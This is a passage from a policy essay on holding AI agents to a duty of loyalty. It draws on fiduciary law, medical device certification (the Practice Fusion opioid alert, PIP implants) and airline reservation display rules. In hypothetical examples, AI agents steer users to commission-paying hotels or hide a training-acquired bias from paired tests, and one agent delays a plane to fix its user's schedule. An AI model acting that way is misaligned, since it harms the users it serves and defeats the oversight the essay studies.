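| Limits on data use | The provider uses data from a task only for that task, or for another purpose that the user has specifically approved | Yes or no for known uses; judgement about what a task needs |
| Obedience to instructions | The agent stays within the user's explicit limits and asks before departing from them | Yes or no in each case; threshold across many cases |
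| Candour | The agent tells the user any fact it has found that would matter to the decision | Judgement |
| Records | The provider keeps a record of the options the agent compared, the payment attached to each and the basis for its choice | Yes or no |
| Residual duty | In all other respects, the agent pursues the user's interests | Judgement |

Even the yes-or-no checks need careful definitions. A hotel chain could avoid paying a commission by buying advertising from the provider instead, so "payment" has to include indirect benefits. Fiduciary law also covers more than payments. In *Rukhadze*, Lord Leggatt stated the rule as a ban on using the client's property, information or opportunities for one's own benefit. A provider that studied its users' bookings and then opened a hotel where demand was highest might breach that rule without being paid by any seller, so the limit on data use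 would have to cover such conduct.

Disclosure is also weaker than consent. A notice on the screen satisfies the payment requirement in the table, but Cedar would have needed its clients' informed consent to keep the fee. A regulator could narrow this gap by testing the notice on ordinary users and requiring that, say, 80% of them can say who is paying the provider and how much. That would replace part of the legal judgement about consent with a threshold, but it would not show that any particular user understood.

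To check for influence, an assessor would use a paired test, running the same request twice and changing only the provider's financial interest. Many AI agents give slightly different answers each time, so the test must allow for some difference, and the number of runs needed to separate bias from chance has to be worked out statistically. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes a 2025 workshop at Stanford where participants called for tests of this kind and suggested independent audits and simulated purchases.

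Candour requires judgement because someone has to decide which facts matter. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that a chatbot should disclose a conflict if a reasonable person would think its ownership, financial interests or political incentives compromise it. For example, a chatbot funded by payday lenders should disclose that funding when a user asks about small-business loans. A laboratory would need a narrower requirement, such as showing the cheapest available option that meets all the user's stated criteria.

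### Removing a conflict or disclosing it

The published proposals differ most over what a provider must do about a conflict of interest. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) proposed one of the earliest sets of criteria in *AI loyalty*. They want designers to eliminate clear conflicts, such as recommendations that financially benefit the system's creators or funders, and they want the system to prominently disclose any that remain. Its goals should be open to users or auditors, preferably with settings that let users choose between, for instance, price and speed. Ideally, it would learn users' values from their choices. Other criteria cover explanations for decisions, the origin of data, and privacy.

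An assessor could check some of these requirements fairly easily, particularly the ban on recommendations that pay the provider. Others are closer to aspirations. An assessor can't measure "extreme regard for privacy", and publishing a modern AI model's goals is hard when its behaviour comes from training and nobody wrote those goals down in full. Aguirre and colleagues anticipate some of this. They distinguish clear disloyalty, where a system makes a worse choice for the user and its creator receives a kickback, from harder cases, where the user's interests are under-specified or the system merely fails to serve them as well as possible. Roughly speaking, a rule can cover the clear cases, but the harder ones need a standard.

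In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) accept clear disclosure of unavoidable conflicts as the minimum, but they also give a good reason to distrust this fallback. If the law merely requires providers to declare conflicts, providers have an incentive to bury the declarations in terms of service. If the law forbids that, notices become so common that people dismiss them unread, as they do with European privacy notices. The limit to "unavoidable" conflicts matters a great deal, because a provider can usually avoid a commission by charging for the service in another way. The group's 2020 paper suggests a test. A provider's revenue may depend on people using the assistant, as with a subscription or the price of a phone, but not on what the assistant does for them. An auditor could check that against the provider's contracts.

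Erickson would let providers disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to answer. Lange (2026) is stricter in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, where he says developers must eliminate a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it by preventing it from affecting their judgment, and if that fails, they must stop the activity. He does not list disclosure as a remedy, because the conflicts that concern him are built into how companies develop AI assistants.

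Lange's main example is that a company may train its assistant on measures of engagement, meaning how long people keep using it. He argues that signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict, measures of satisfaction are an imperfect substitute, and measures tied to retention or revenue create a real conflict. His remedies include separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how the assistant treats users, having training independently reviewed, and recording the reasons for design decisions. An inspector could check that each of these exists, but it is harder to check that the separation works.

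His argument also challenges the paired test. Like the Minnesota court, Lange holds that a conflict breaches the duty even if the resulting advice is good. Correcting the assistant's answers does not remove the company's interest in engagement, which will affect its next decision too. A system could therefore pass every behavioural test while its provider remained in breach. But Lange is less strict when he applies the duty to developers. He lets them consider commercial factors and forbids acting on them only when doing so "exclusively" trades the user's interests against the developer's. A commission that also paid for a better search service might be allowed under that wording. For commissions, at least, a flat ban would be stricter than Lange's version and easier to check.

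### A hotel booking with a commission

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a room for one night. Hotel A costs $180 and pays the provider a 12% commission. Hotel B costs $150 and pays no commission. The hotels are equally good, but the agent books A. The user loses $30 and the provider gains $21.60. The other $8.40 goes to hotel A, so even if the provider had to hand over its profit to the user, the user would still be $8.40 worse off than with hotel B.

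The provider fails the payment requirement if it hid the commission. If the agent displayed "we earn $21.60 from this booking", the provider would pass, but the user might still pay $180 because the notice did not mention hotel B. A narrow candour requirement addresses this by making the agent show the cheapest hotel that meets the user's criteria. The paired test should also detect the bias, since an agent steered by the commission would switch to B once the commission was removed. But if the agent searches only among hotels that pay commission, removing A's commission might just send the user to another paying hotel, so the assessor would need a version of the test in which B pays too.

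The booking violates the obedience requirement only if the user asked for something like "the cheapest decent hotel". If the instruction was "under $200", the agent complied with it. The data rule is relevant only if the agent used what it knew about the user to guess that $180 would be acceptable. Records alone would not prevent the booking, but they would show that the agent had found B and rejected it. The residual duty also covers the case, but the narrower requirements make it unnecessary here.

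A flat-rate arrangement would change the incentive without banning commissions. If both hotels paid 12%, the provider would earn $21.60 from A and $18 from B, so it would still gain $3.60 by choosing the more expensive room. If both paid the same fixed fee, it would have no reason to prefer either. The provider would still prefer a booking to no booking, as Cedar preferred a purchase to none.

#### When the hotels differ

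Suppose that hotel A is closer to the station and has quieter rooms. Let *q* be the amount, in dollars, that a particular user would pay for those advantages. A loyal agent books A when *q* is more than the $30 difference in price. An agent that counts a dollar for its provider as equal to a dollar for its user books A when *q* + 21.60 is more than 30, that is, when *q* is more than 8.40. Users who value the advantages at between $8.40 and $30 get the wrong hotel because of the commission.

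In the original example, the hotels are equally good, so *q* is zero and this agent correctly books B, because a $21.60 commission does not outweigh a $30 saving. It would book A only if it valued a dollar for the provider at least about 1.39 times as much as a dollar for the user. An assessor who tested only identical hotels would catch flagrant steering but miss this milder kind, which may be more common because it is easier to defend, since the provider can point to the station and the quiet rooms whenever the agent recommends A.

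The narrow candour requirement is weaker here because the agent can show hotel B as the cheapest option and still describe A as better value. Nobody can check that claim without knowing *q*, which varies from user to user. The paired test works better because both runs involve the same hotels and the same user. If *q* is 20, the agent books A with the commission and B without it, so the assessor can see the commission's effect without deciding which hotel is better. If *q* is 5 or 40, the agent makes the same choice either way and the test shows nothing, so the assessor has to look for close cases.

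A paired test can still miss a bias that the agent acquired in training. A provider might train its agent on bookings made when commissions determined how hotels were ranked. The agent could learn to prefer the large chains that paid commissions, even when it has no information about them. Changing the commission in a test would then not change its recommendations. The assessor would have to examine how the provider trained the agent, or fall back on the residual duty and argue about whether the chain hotels were better for the user.

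#### When the user's wishes are unclear

The requirements are least useful for a request such as "find me somewhere nice for Saturday", which contains no limit to obey and no criteria for comparing hotels. Benthall and Shekman's procedure for designing and auditing AI systems is useful here because it requires identifying users' interests before assessing loyalty. The designer first establishes the context in which the system operates and whom it serves, then assesses those people's interests and combines them if there are several. The designer then checks whether the system is loyal to those interests. The last step is to assess care, which concerns competence and foreseeable harm.

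The procedure works best when the context is narrow. A hotel-booking agent has a recognisable role, whereas a general assistant may book a room, discuss a divorce and recommend a pension in one afternoon. Combining interests is also difficult, for instance when two users want the last room at hotel B. For this, Benthall and Shekman borrow the duty of impartiality from trust and company law. It allows a fiduciary to treat people unequally as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism determines the balance. The agent could give the room to whoever asked first, but not to whoever brought its provider more revenue, and an assessor could test whether it complied.

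For assessing an individual's interests, they discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from what they do. It starts from a standard model of choice:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* × E[*V*(*s′*)] ]

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*. The person chooses the action *a* that gives the largest sum of the immediate reward, *r*, and the expected value of the next situation, *s′*. The factor *β*, between 0 and 1, represents patience. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed choices, but many rewards can explain the same choices. A user who always booked cheap hotels may like simple rooms, have been short of money, or have been following an employer's limit. People also act against their own interests, which is sometimes why they want an adviser. And if the inferred reward leaves out something the user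 cares about, an agent that pursues it single-mindedly can do great harm.

Even a perfect estimate of what users want would not settle whether the agent should do as they ask or what is best for them. Benthall and Shekman describe an obedience model of loyalty and a best-interests model, and prefer the second because users cannot give complete instructions to a complex system. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. This barely inconveniences the user, but a system that refused to book a casino hotel for someone with a gambling problem would be overriding a clear choice. Erickson would have the system warn the user and perhaps suggest a helpline, and refuse only in the most serious cases. Two conscientious assessors could disagree about which cases are serious enough.

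Other people's interests set a further limit. Aguirre and colleagues discuss computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a user who has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife and one with a visiting secretary-general. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would follow the user's own values and manners, while giving everyone else's interests at least a minimum weight. That minimum would have to come from outside the duty of loyalty, because otherwise an assistant whose user cared nothing for others would disregard them too.

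Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by choosing a default. Trust law did this with the prudent investor rule, which defines beneficiaries' interests largely in terms of modern portfolio theory, a method for balancing risk against return. A trustee therefore doesn't necessarily have to sell certain shares because one beneficiary objects to them politically. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a statute could define users' interests in a similar way, but they describe their own procedure as necessary at best and never sufficient for compliance. A default for hotel agents might be to ask about price once and, if the user doesn't answer, to recommend the cheapest room above a certain review score. An assessor could then mark the agent's response to "somewhere nice for Saturday" as right or wrong, but the agent would have to recommend that room even if a traveller who didn't answer was hoping for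 a sea view.

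## What do medical device rules show about certifying trust before sale?

Medical law also has to decide what is good for a particular person. It imposes a duty of loyalty on doctors and product regulation on the devices they use. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), for example, a doctor recommended removing a leukaemia patient's spleen without disclosing his own research and financial interest in the patient's cells. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any personal interest that may affect their medical judgment, even though the patient had not alleged that the operation lacked a medical purpose.

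### How a blood pressure monitor reaches the market

Medical device regulators have found a way to check whether a product is "good for the patient." Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a company that wants to sell a home blood pressure monitor first declares the device's intended purpose, such as measuring blood pressure in adults at home. The regulation defines this purpose by what the company says in the label, the instructions, the advertising and its clinical evaluation, so the company cannot easily tell customers one thing and assessors another.

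The purpose helps determine the risk class. The EU has four classes, from class I (such as wheelchairs) to class III (such as heart valves). The monitor belongs in class IIa, so a notified body has to assess it, whereas manufacturers of most class I devices assess their own.

The manufacturer must then show that the risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, but only for the device's intended purpose. The regulation defines a clinical benefit as a positive effect on health, expressed in "meaningful, measurable, patient-relevant" outcomes. A blood pressure monitor benefits patients by being accurate. The international standard ISO 81060-2 describes a study of at least 85 people that compares the monitor's readings with those trained observers take using a cuff and stethoscope. The monitor's average error may not exceed 5 millimetres of mercury, and the standard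 deviation of its errors may not exceed 8. To sell the monitor for use in pregnancy, the manufacturer needs further evidence, because a device that is accurate for most adults may be inaccurate for pregnant women.

The manufacturer also needs a quality system, with written procedures for areas such as design, purchasing, production and complaints. The notified body audits this system at least once a year. Once the monitor is on sale, the manufacturer must collect evidence about how it performs and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. The manufacturer must also tell the notified body about substantial changes before making them.

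In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes and normally reviews applications itself. The monitor is in class II, so its manufacturer must show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, which includes having the same intended use. Most class III devices need full approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Manufacturers must run a quality system, report deaths and serious injuries, and return to the FDA before making changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 amendment lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, which is particularly useful for frequently updated software.

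Approval does not mean that a device is the best choice for a given patient. If a doctor recommends the more expensive of two approved monitors in return for a commission, both monitors are still safe. The law deals with the doctor's disloyalty separately, through professional duties and rules on payments. An AI agent that books hotels makes the choice itself, so approving it the way the FDA approves a monitor would not test whether it chooses loyally.

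### The opioid maker's alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. It earned money from drug companies, partly through clinical decision support alerts, which suggest a test or treatment while the doctor has the patient's record open. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the document setting out the criminal charges, describes how an opioid manufacturer bought one of these alerts. It calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

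The two companies first discussed using the software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue the idea. By March 2015 the manufacturer was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert that would prompt doctors to assess pain, and calculated that the manufacturer would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. An employee told colleagues to leave this figure out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

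The manufacturer paid $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and the rest for an analysis of past data. The money came in equal shares from the marketing budgets of three opioid brands, and marketing staff helped design the alert. The contract nevertheless stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the manufacturer's products.

The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. It first prompted doctors to record a pain score. If a patient repeatedly scored four or more out of ten, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire and then a treatment plan. Doctors chose from an alphabetical list of ten options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and opioids, among them the extended-release kind the manufacturer sold.

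In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. The CDC preferred other treatments, and advised doctors who did start a patient on opioids to use the immediate-release kind. A doctor at each company read the guideline but still approved the alert, which did not reflect the CDC's advice.

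Prosecutors alleged that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, based on evidence that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison may overstate the effect if the doctors who saw the alert also treated more people in pain. Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks but did not admit that the alert led to the extra prescriptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) required it to do so only if it broke the agreement.

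The company agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a criminal fine of $25,398,300, civil payments of $118,642,000, and forfeiture of the $959,700 it had received. The civil payments also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The forfeiture resembles the order against the Minnesota agent who lost his whole commission, except that the money went to the government instead of the doctors or patients the alert had misled.

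#### Why certification missed it

Practice Fusion's software had a federal certificate. Doctors needed certified software to qualify for incentive payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Government-authorised bodies certified the software against published criteria. The incentive programme also encouraged alerts. Practice Fusion's customer post *Clinical Decision Support Rule* (2011) explained that doctors had to implement at least one decision-support rule to meet the programme's conditions.

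The certification criteria published for 2014 required software to let doctors look up who had funded the development of an alert. This rule covered what the software could display. It did not make the certifier review each alert that a company might add later, or find out what a sponsor expected for its money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* in the civil case does not list the funding rule among the criteria that Practice Fusion allegedly failed, which concerned the export of patient records and the use of standard medical vocabularies. Yet the same agreement describes the sponsored alerts as looking like unbiased medical information.

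The certifier allegedly missed technical failures too. Prosecutors claimed that Practice Fusion falsely told the certifier that doctors could export all their patients' records in a standard form, and that it switched off the export feature after obtaining the certificate.

A paired test would probably also have missed the alert, because the finished software contained no payment for a tester to change. A medical reviewer would have been more likely to catch it, because the list of treatments could be compared with the CDC guideline, and the list presented extended-release opioids as equal to safer options. There is no comparable guideline for hotel bookings.

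Practice Fusion was already collecting data that a regulator would have wanted. In December 2016 it told the manufacturer that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. Its figures also showed that only 39% of patients treated with these drugs reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared, although patients with the most stubborn pain may have been more likely to receive them. But at a public symposium the companies presented a poster with a more reassuring finding, that the share of treatment plans mentioning opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The poster did not analyse how many opioids doctors had prescribed.

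#### How prosecutors found out

The evidence in the charges consists largely of internal emails, presentations and contracts, none of which Practice Fusion volunteered. According to the deferred prosecution agreement, the company repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit what it handed over under subpoena, so prosecutors carried out part of the investigation covertly. The company removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

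Prosecutors also had a suitable law in the federal Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids companies to take payment for recommending goods that federal health programmes pay for. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any patient had received the wrong drug. The statute would not apply to a commission on a hotel room.

The settlement then created something close to a loyalty assessment before release. Practice Fusion had to hire an outside organisation for three years and get its approval before introducing any sponsored alert. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), that organisation had to use medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor to ensure that alerts were medically appropriate and "commercially neutral". Lawyers can therefore write such a requirement, but Practice Fusion's reviewers soon had trouble applying it. The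 U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022) reports prosecutors' claims that the company denied the organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, and did not replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement, but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

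The certifier of Practice Fusion's software was not looking for kickbacks, whereas the inspectors of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, missed a fraud in the very product they had certified. PIP's approved design used medical-grade silicone, but for years the company filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body responsible for PIP, visited the company eight times but never examined its business records or had the implants tested. It announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants increased. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

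Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if it had checked delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen which silicone PIP was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law.

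This ruling required rather little of inspectors. A notified body that never examines the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to examine them. But the court was interpreting a directive from 1993, and lawmakers had already begun to ask for more. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies compare the quantity of critical raw materials a manufacturer buys with the number of devices it makes. The 2017 regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and, normally, tests on a sample of devices.

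Comparing quantities would work for loyalty too. An assessor could compare the commissions in a travel company's accounts with those its AI agent disclosed to users. If the accounts showed $10 million and the disclosures added up to $6 million, the assessor would know that some commissions had not been disclosed, without judging any hotels.

### Decision-support software under current FDA rules

The FDA might not review Practice Fusion's alert even today. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on January 29, 2026, explains the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded:

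1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

None of these criteria concerns who pays for the recommendation. The fourth comes closest, because a sponsor's money could be part of the reason a treatment appears on a list. But the guidance calls for explanations of such things as the software's purpose, its data and the studies behind it, and does not mention payments. It also does not address the labelling rules for software distributed by or for drug companies.

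The FDA's recent changes have mostly loosened its rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had complained that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions not found in the statute. The revised guidance lets developers offer a single recommendation, without FDA enforcement, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it first issued the revised guidance.

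Practice Fusion would have a good argument that its alert falls outside the device rules, because it used ordinary information from patients' records, addressed doctors and offered a list of options. The guidance gives a prompt for a pain assessment before a patient leaves hospital as an example of software that can fall outside those rules. The FDA could reply that the alert left out material information, the CDC's advice. The health secretary can also order that software be treated as a device if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

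Both replies concern the quality of the medical advice, so neither would help against a sponsored alert that gave good advice. Docnotes' *When sponsored CDS is a crime* (2020), a first-hand account of work on such alerts, describes how the maker of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, wanted to sponsor an alert about patients who might benefit from statins. The alert followed medical evidence and named no particular drug, but the author wondered how doctors would know that a drug company had paid for it. *Moore* involved a similar problem, a doctor's undisclosed financial interest.

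### What a loyalty regulator could borrow

Software that gives medical recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some lower-risk products. Whether a general assistant is covered depends heavily on what its provider claims about it. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns developers that intended use and marketing still determine much of their regulatory risk. A provider may therefore advertise its assistant for writing and research, while users ask it about chest pain.

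A loyalty regulator would face the same difficulty. If an assistant's declared purpose were "to help with whatever the user asks", an assessor would have no outcome to measure. The FDA handles products that combine medical and other functions more practically, by assessing the medical ones. A loyalty regulator could similarly require a separate declaration of purpose for each function that spends users' money or ranks things for sale. For hotel booking, the purpose might be "to find the cheapest room that meets the user's criteria and book it once the user agrees". An assessor could test that claim, but the certificate would still not cover most conversations about a divorce or a career.

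Practice Fusion promised in its contract to follow national guidelines, but the opioid manufacturer's internal documents gave the objective as increasing prescriptions of extended-release opioids. A provider should therefore also have to declare who pays it when someone uses the function, and let an auditor compare the answer with its contracts. Similarly, the FDA already requires companies applying for approval to disclose certain financial interests of the investigators who ran their clinical studies, because those interests could bias the results.

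Post-market monitoring suits loyalty well because steering that cannot be detected in a single booking may be obvious in data from a million bookings. A provider could report how much more its users paid than the price of the cheapest room meeting their criteria, with separate figures for hotels that pay commission and hotels that do not. A difference between the two figures would not prove disloyalty, since the hotels might differ in quality, but it would help the regulator decide what to investigate. The regulator would have to choose the measure itself, or providers could pick one that made them look good, as Practice Fusion and its sponsor did for their poster.

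Change control, the rules on altering a product after approval, would need a wider scope than it has for devices. Practice Fusion allegedly disabled a certified feature, and a loyalty regulator could respond to such changes as the FDA does, by requiring a new assessment of important ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required the company to keep every version of its code that it relied on for certification, so that investigators could later check what the certifier had seen. But an AI agent's provider can acquire a new conflict of interest without changing the code, for example by signing a commission agreement with a hotel chain, so such an agreement should count as a change too. The regulator could approve a plan in advance that lets the provider update its model freely as long as it keeps passing the paired tests, but requires the provider to return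 to the regulator before accepting a new kind of payment.

A laboratory can check a blood pressure monitor against a stethoscope reading, and a chemical test can identify industrial silicone in an implant, but loyalty has no equivalent test. Some measurement might still be possible, since device regulators also accept less physical outcomes, such as patients' own reports of pain. A regulator could randomly assign users to two versions of a hotel agent, one that earned commissions and one that did not, and compare what they paid and how satisfied they were. That would estimate the average harm from commissions, but it would not detect a breach like Cedar's or that of the doctor in *Moore*, where the wrong was the undisclosed interest.

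## Have regulators already imposed loyalty on booking software and financial advice?

American airline regulators faced an early version of the hotel booking problem in the 1980s, when travel agents depended on software that belonged to the airlines. The regulators set rules for the order in which the software listed flights, rather than trying to measure how well it served travellers.

### How airlines tilted the screen

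From the mid-1970s, several large airlines put terminals for their computer reservation systems in travel agents' offices. Agents used the systems to compare and book flights, including those of rival airlines. By 1985 the systems handled 57% of all airline ticket sales by value, according to the federal appeals court decision in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985). Rival airlines paid for their listings, but the airline that owned the system decided where they appeared.

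The court imagined a customer who wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00, and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it treats Frontier's flight as 30 minutes from the requested time and United's as 25, and lists United first. The screen showed the true departure times, so an alert travel agent would not be fooled. But each screen held only eight flights, and biases like this could push a convenient flight onto a second screen that a busy travel agent never opened.

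The bias affected which flights were booked. In *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, Rezendes (1988) told a congressional subcommittee that travel agents were more likely to book flights near the top of the list. Rezendes was testifying for the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Airlines that owned a system estimated that, before regulators intervened, it had raised their revenue by 9% to 24%.

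### The 1984 ban and how owners adapted

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, banned biased displays on airline-owned booking systems from November 1984. The Seventh Circuit upheld the rules after United challenged them. The Department of Transportation later took over the Board's role and revised the rules. According to the Department's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), the revised rules prohibited a system from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights, and required it to apply its criteria consistently in every market. Each system could still choose its own criteria, such as departure time or journey length, and sell on-screen advertising.

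An assessor could check this rule with a variant of the paired test. If swapping the names "United" and "Frontier" changes the order of the flights, the system is using the airline's identity.

The owners' advantage shrank less than one might expect. Rezendes reported that, again by the owners' estimates, their systems still raised revenue by 9% to 15% after the ban. The Department of Transportation estimated 12% to 40%, and attributed the remaining gain to a "halo effect", the goodwill from the continuing business relationship between an airline and the travel agents who used its system. Contracts strengthened that relationship. They commonly ran for five years, and American's required an agency to keep making at least 75% as many bookings through the system as in a base period. Of 24,693 subscribing agencies, only 1,107 switched systems in 1986.

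These estimates warrant some caution because an airline's system was usually most popular where the airline itself was strong. American's system had a 91% share in Dallas, one of the airline's hubs, where travel agents would have sold many American tickets anyway. Still, the estimates suggest that a ban on biased ranking left much of the conflict of interest in place.

Owners also biased their displays with ranking criteria that looked neutral. In the mid-1990s Apollo, a system that United owned with several other airlines, began to favour connecting flights over flights that made one stop without a change of plane. This suited large airlines that routed passengers through hubs. Apollo could list an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank below connecting services that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year.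 The Department of Transportation found that it had to restrict specific ranking formulas as well as the use of airline names in rankings.

Swapping the airlines' names would not have exposed Apollo's bias, because its formula would have treated United's one-stop flights just as badly, but this penalty hurt United less than its rivals. To catch such a bias, an assessor has to look at which airlines gain from a formula and ask whether travellers have any reason to want it. An AI agent that learned to prefer large hotel chains would be hard to catch for the same reason.

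The bias could also move to travel agencies, which the rules left free to arrange their own displays. American Airlines at one time offered agencies software that strongly favored its flights. The Department of Transportation proposed banning such software in 2002 but dropped the idea. Many agencies also received extra commission for shifting bookings to particular airlines.

### From a ban to a warning label

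By 2004 every American airline had sold its stake in the booking systems, and airlines were selling more tickets through their own websites. The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire that January but kept the ban on biased displays until July 31, 2004. It expected the systems' operators to sell favourable display positions to airlines if it lifted the ban at once, and hoped that six more months, together with the growth of the internet, would limit the harm. The Department of Justice also favoured deregulation, on the assumption that the airlines had left the business for good, and wanted regulators to scrutinise any attempt to buy back in.

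Some critics thought the ban had never been necessary. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Alaska could have outbid United for a better position or cut its fares. Others said dissatisfied customers could switch travel agencies. The Department of Transportation replied that customers would rarely know why they were offered a worse flight, and might assume the better one was full. It also rejected a comparison with supermarkets that sell shelf space, because shoppers can see the whole shelf, whereas travellers never saw the travel agent's screen. When an AI agent books a flight unprompted, the user sees even less, since there may be no list.

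The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, raised the free-speech objection that troubled Balkin, arguing that rules on displays violated the First Amendment. The Department of Transportation replied that the government may restrict misleading commercial speech, and that its rules did not stop anyone from listing or advertising any flight. This defence does not require a fiduciary relationship, so it could help a regulator who wanted to ban paid steering by AI agents. But the department was defending its own rule, which lapsed a few months later.

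The United States regulated flight search again in 2016, with a weaker rule that covers consumer websites as well as travel agents' systems. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), which was still in force in July 2026, a flight search tool may favour particular airlines if a notice at the top of each page of results discloses it. But if a user asks for the lowest fare, the flights that best meet that request must still rank above the others. This resembles the requirement that a hotel agent show the cheapest room meeting the user's criteria.

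The notice does not have to mention incentive payments because, as the Department of Transportation explained in *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016), they would be hard to define, commercially sensitive and possibly confusing to consumers. A traveller can therefore learn that a website favours an airline without learning that the airline paid for it. Cedar could not have kept its fee by giving such a notice.

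### The European code

The European Union adopted its own code of conduct for reservation systems in 1989 and replaced it in 2009 with *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009*, which prescribes the ranking in more detail than the American rules did. The main display must list flights either by fare or with nonstop flights first, ordered by departure time, followed by all other options, ordered by total journey time. Apollo's formula would have violated this rule, because an Alaska flight with a shorter journey time would have had to rank above the slower connections.

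The code also closes two of the gaps that American airlines exploited. Travel agents must use a neutral display when they inform a consumer, unless the consumer's stated preference requires a different one. An airline with a controlling or influential stake in a system may not make a travel agent's commission depend on using it. The European Commission can fine offenders up to 10% of their annual turnover.

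Every four years, each system must submit an independently audited report on its ownership and governance, but not on its rankings. The Commission may object to the choice of auditor and order further audits, but the display rules are not among the subjects the code names for these. The code thus requires routine checks for a conflict of interest and leaves biased rankings largely to complaints and investigations. That made sense while airlines owned the systems, because ownership was the main source of the conflict and was easy to document. But the regular audit would not reveal that an airline with no stake in a system was paying for a better position.

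The code remains in force, but the European Commission wants to replace it. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would extend neutral ranking to websites and apps that sell air, rail, bus and ferry tickets to consumers, except those of small and medium-sized companies. Their default ranking would have to order journeys by one or more listed criteria, such as final price, travel time or emissions. Transport operators could pay for prominence only in a ranking the user had asked for, and paid offers would have to be labelled. The ownership audits would end because airlines no longer own the booking systems.

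The proposal followed a 2020 evaluation of the code, which found that neutral displays still mattered because travel agents relied heavily on the systems. It also found that the code had not corrected the imbalance in bargaining power between the systems and airlines of different sizes. In September 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, backed a single digital booking system in its opinions on the wider package of passenger laws, according to its *Transport* (2026). The European Parliament's *Passenger package* (2026), a research briefing from October, criticised the Commission's impact assessment for lacking stand-alone alternatives.

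An AI agent that sells tickets from competing operators could well fall within the proposal's definitions. But the ranking rules apply to what a service displays, and an agent that buys one ticket may display nothing. To cover such an agent, legislators would have to extend the rules to the choice of ticket, for example by requiring the agent to buy whatever a neutral ranking would have put first. The proposal does not cover hotel bookings.

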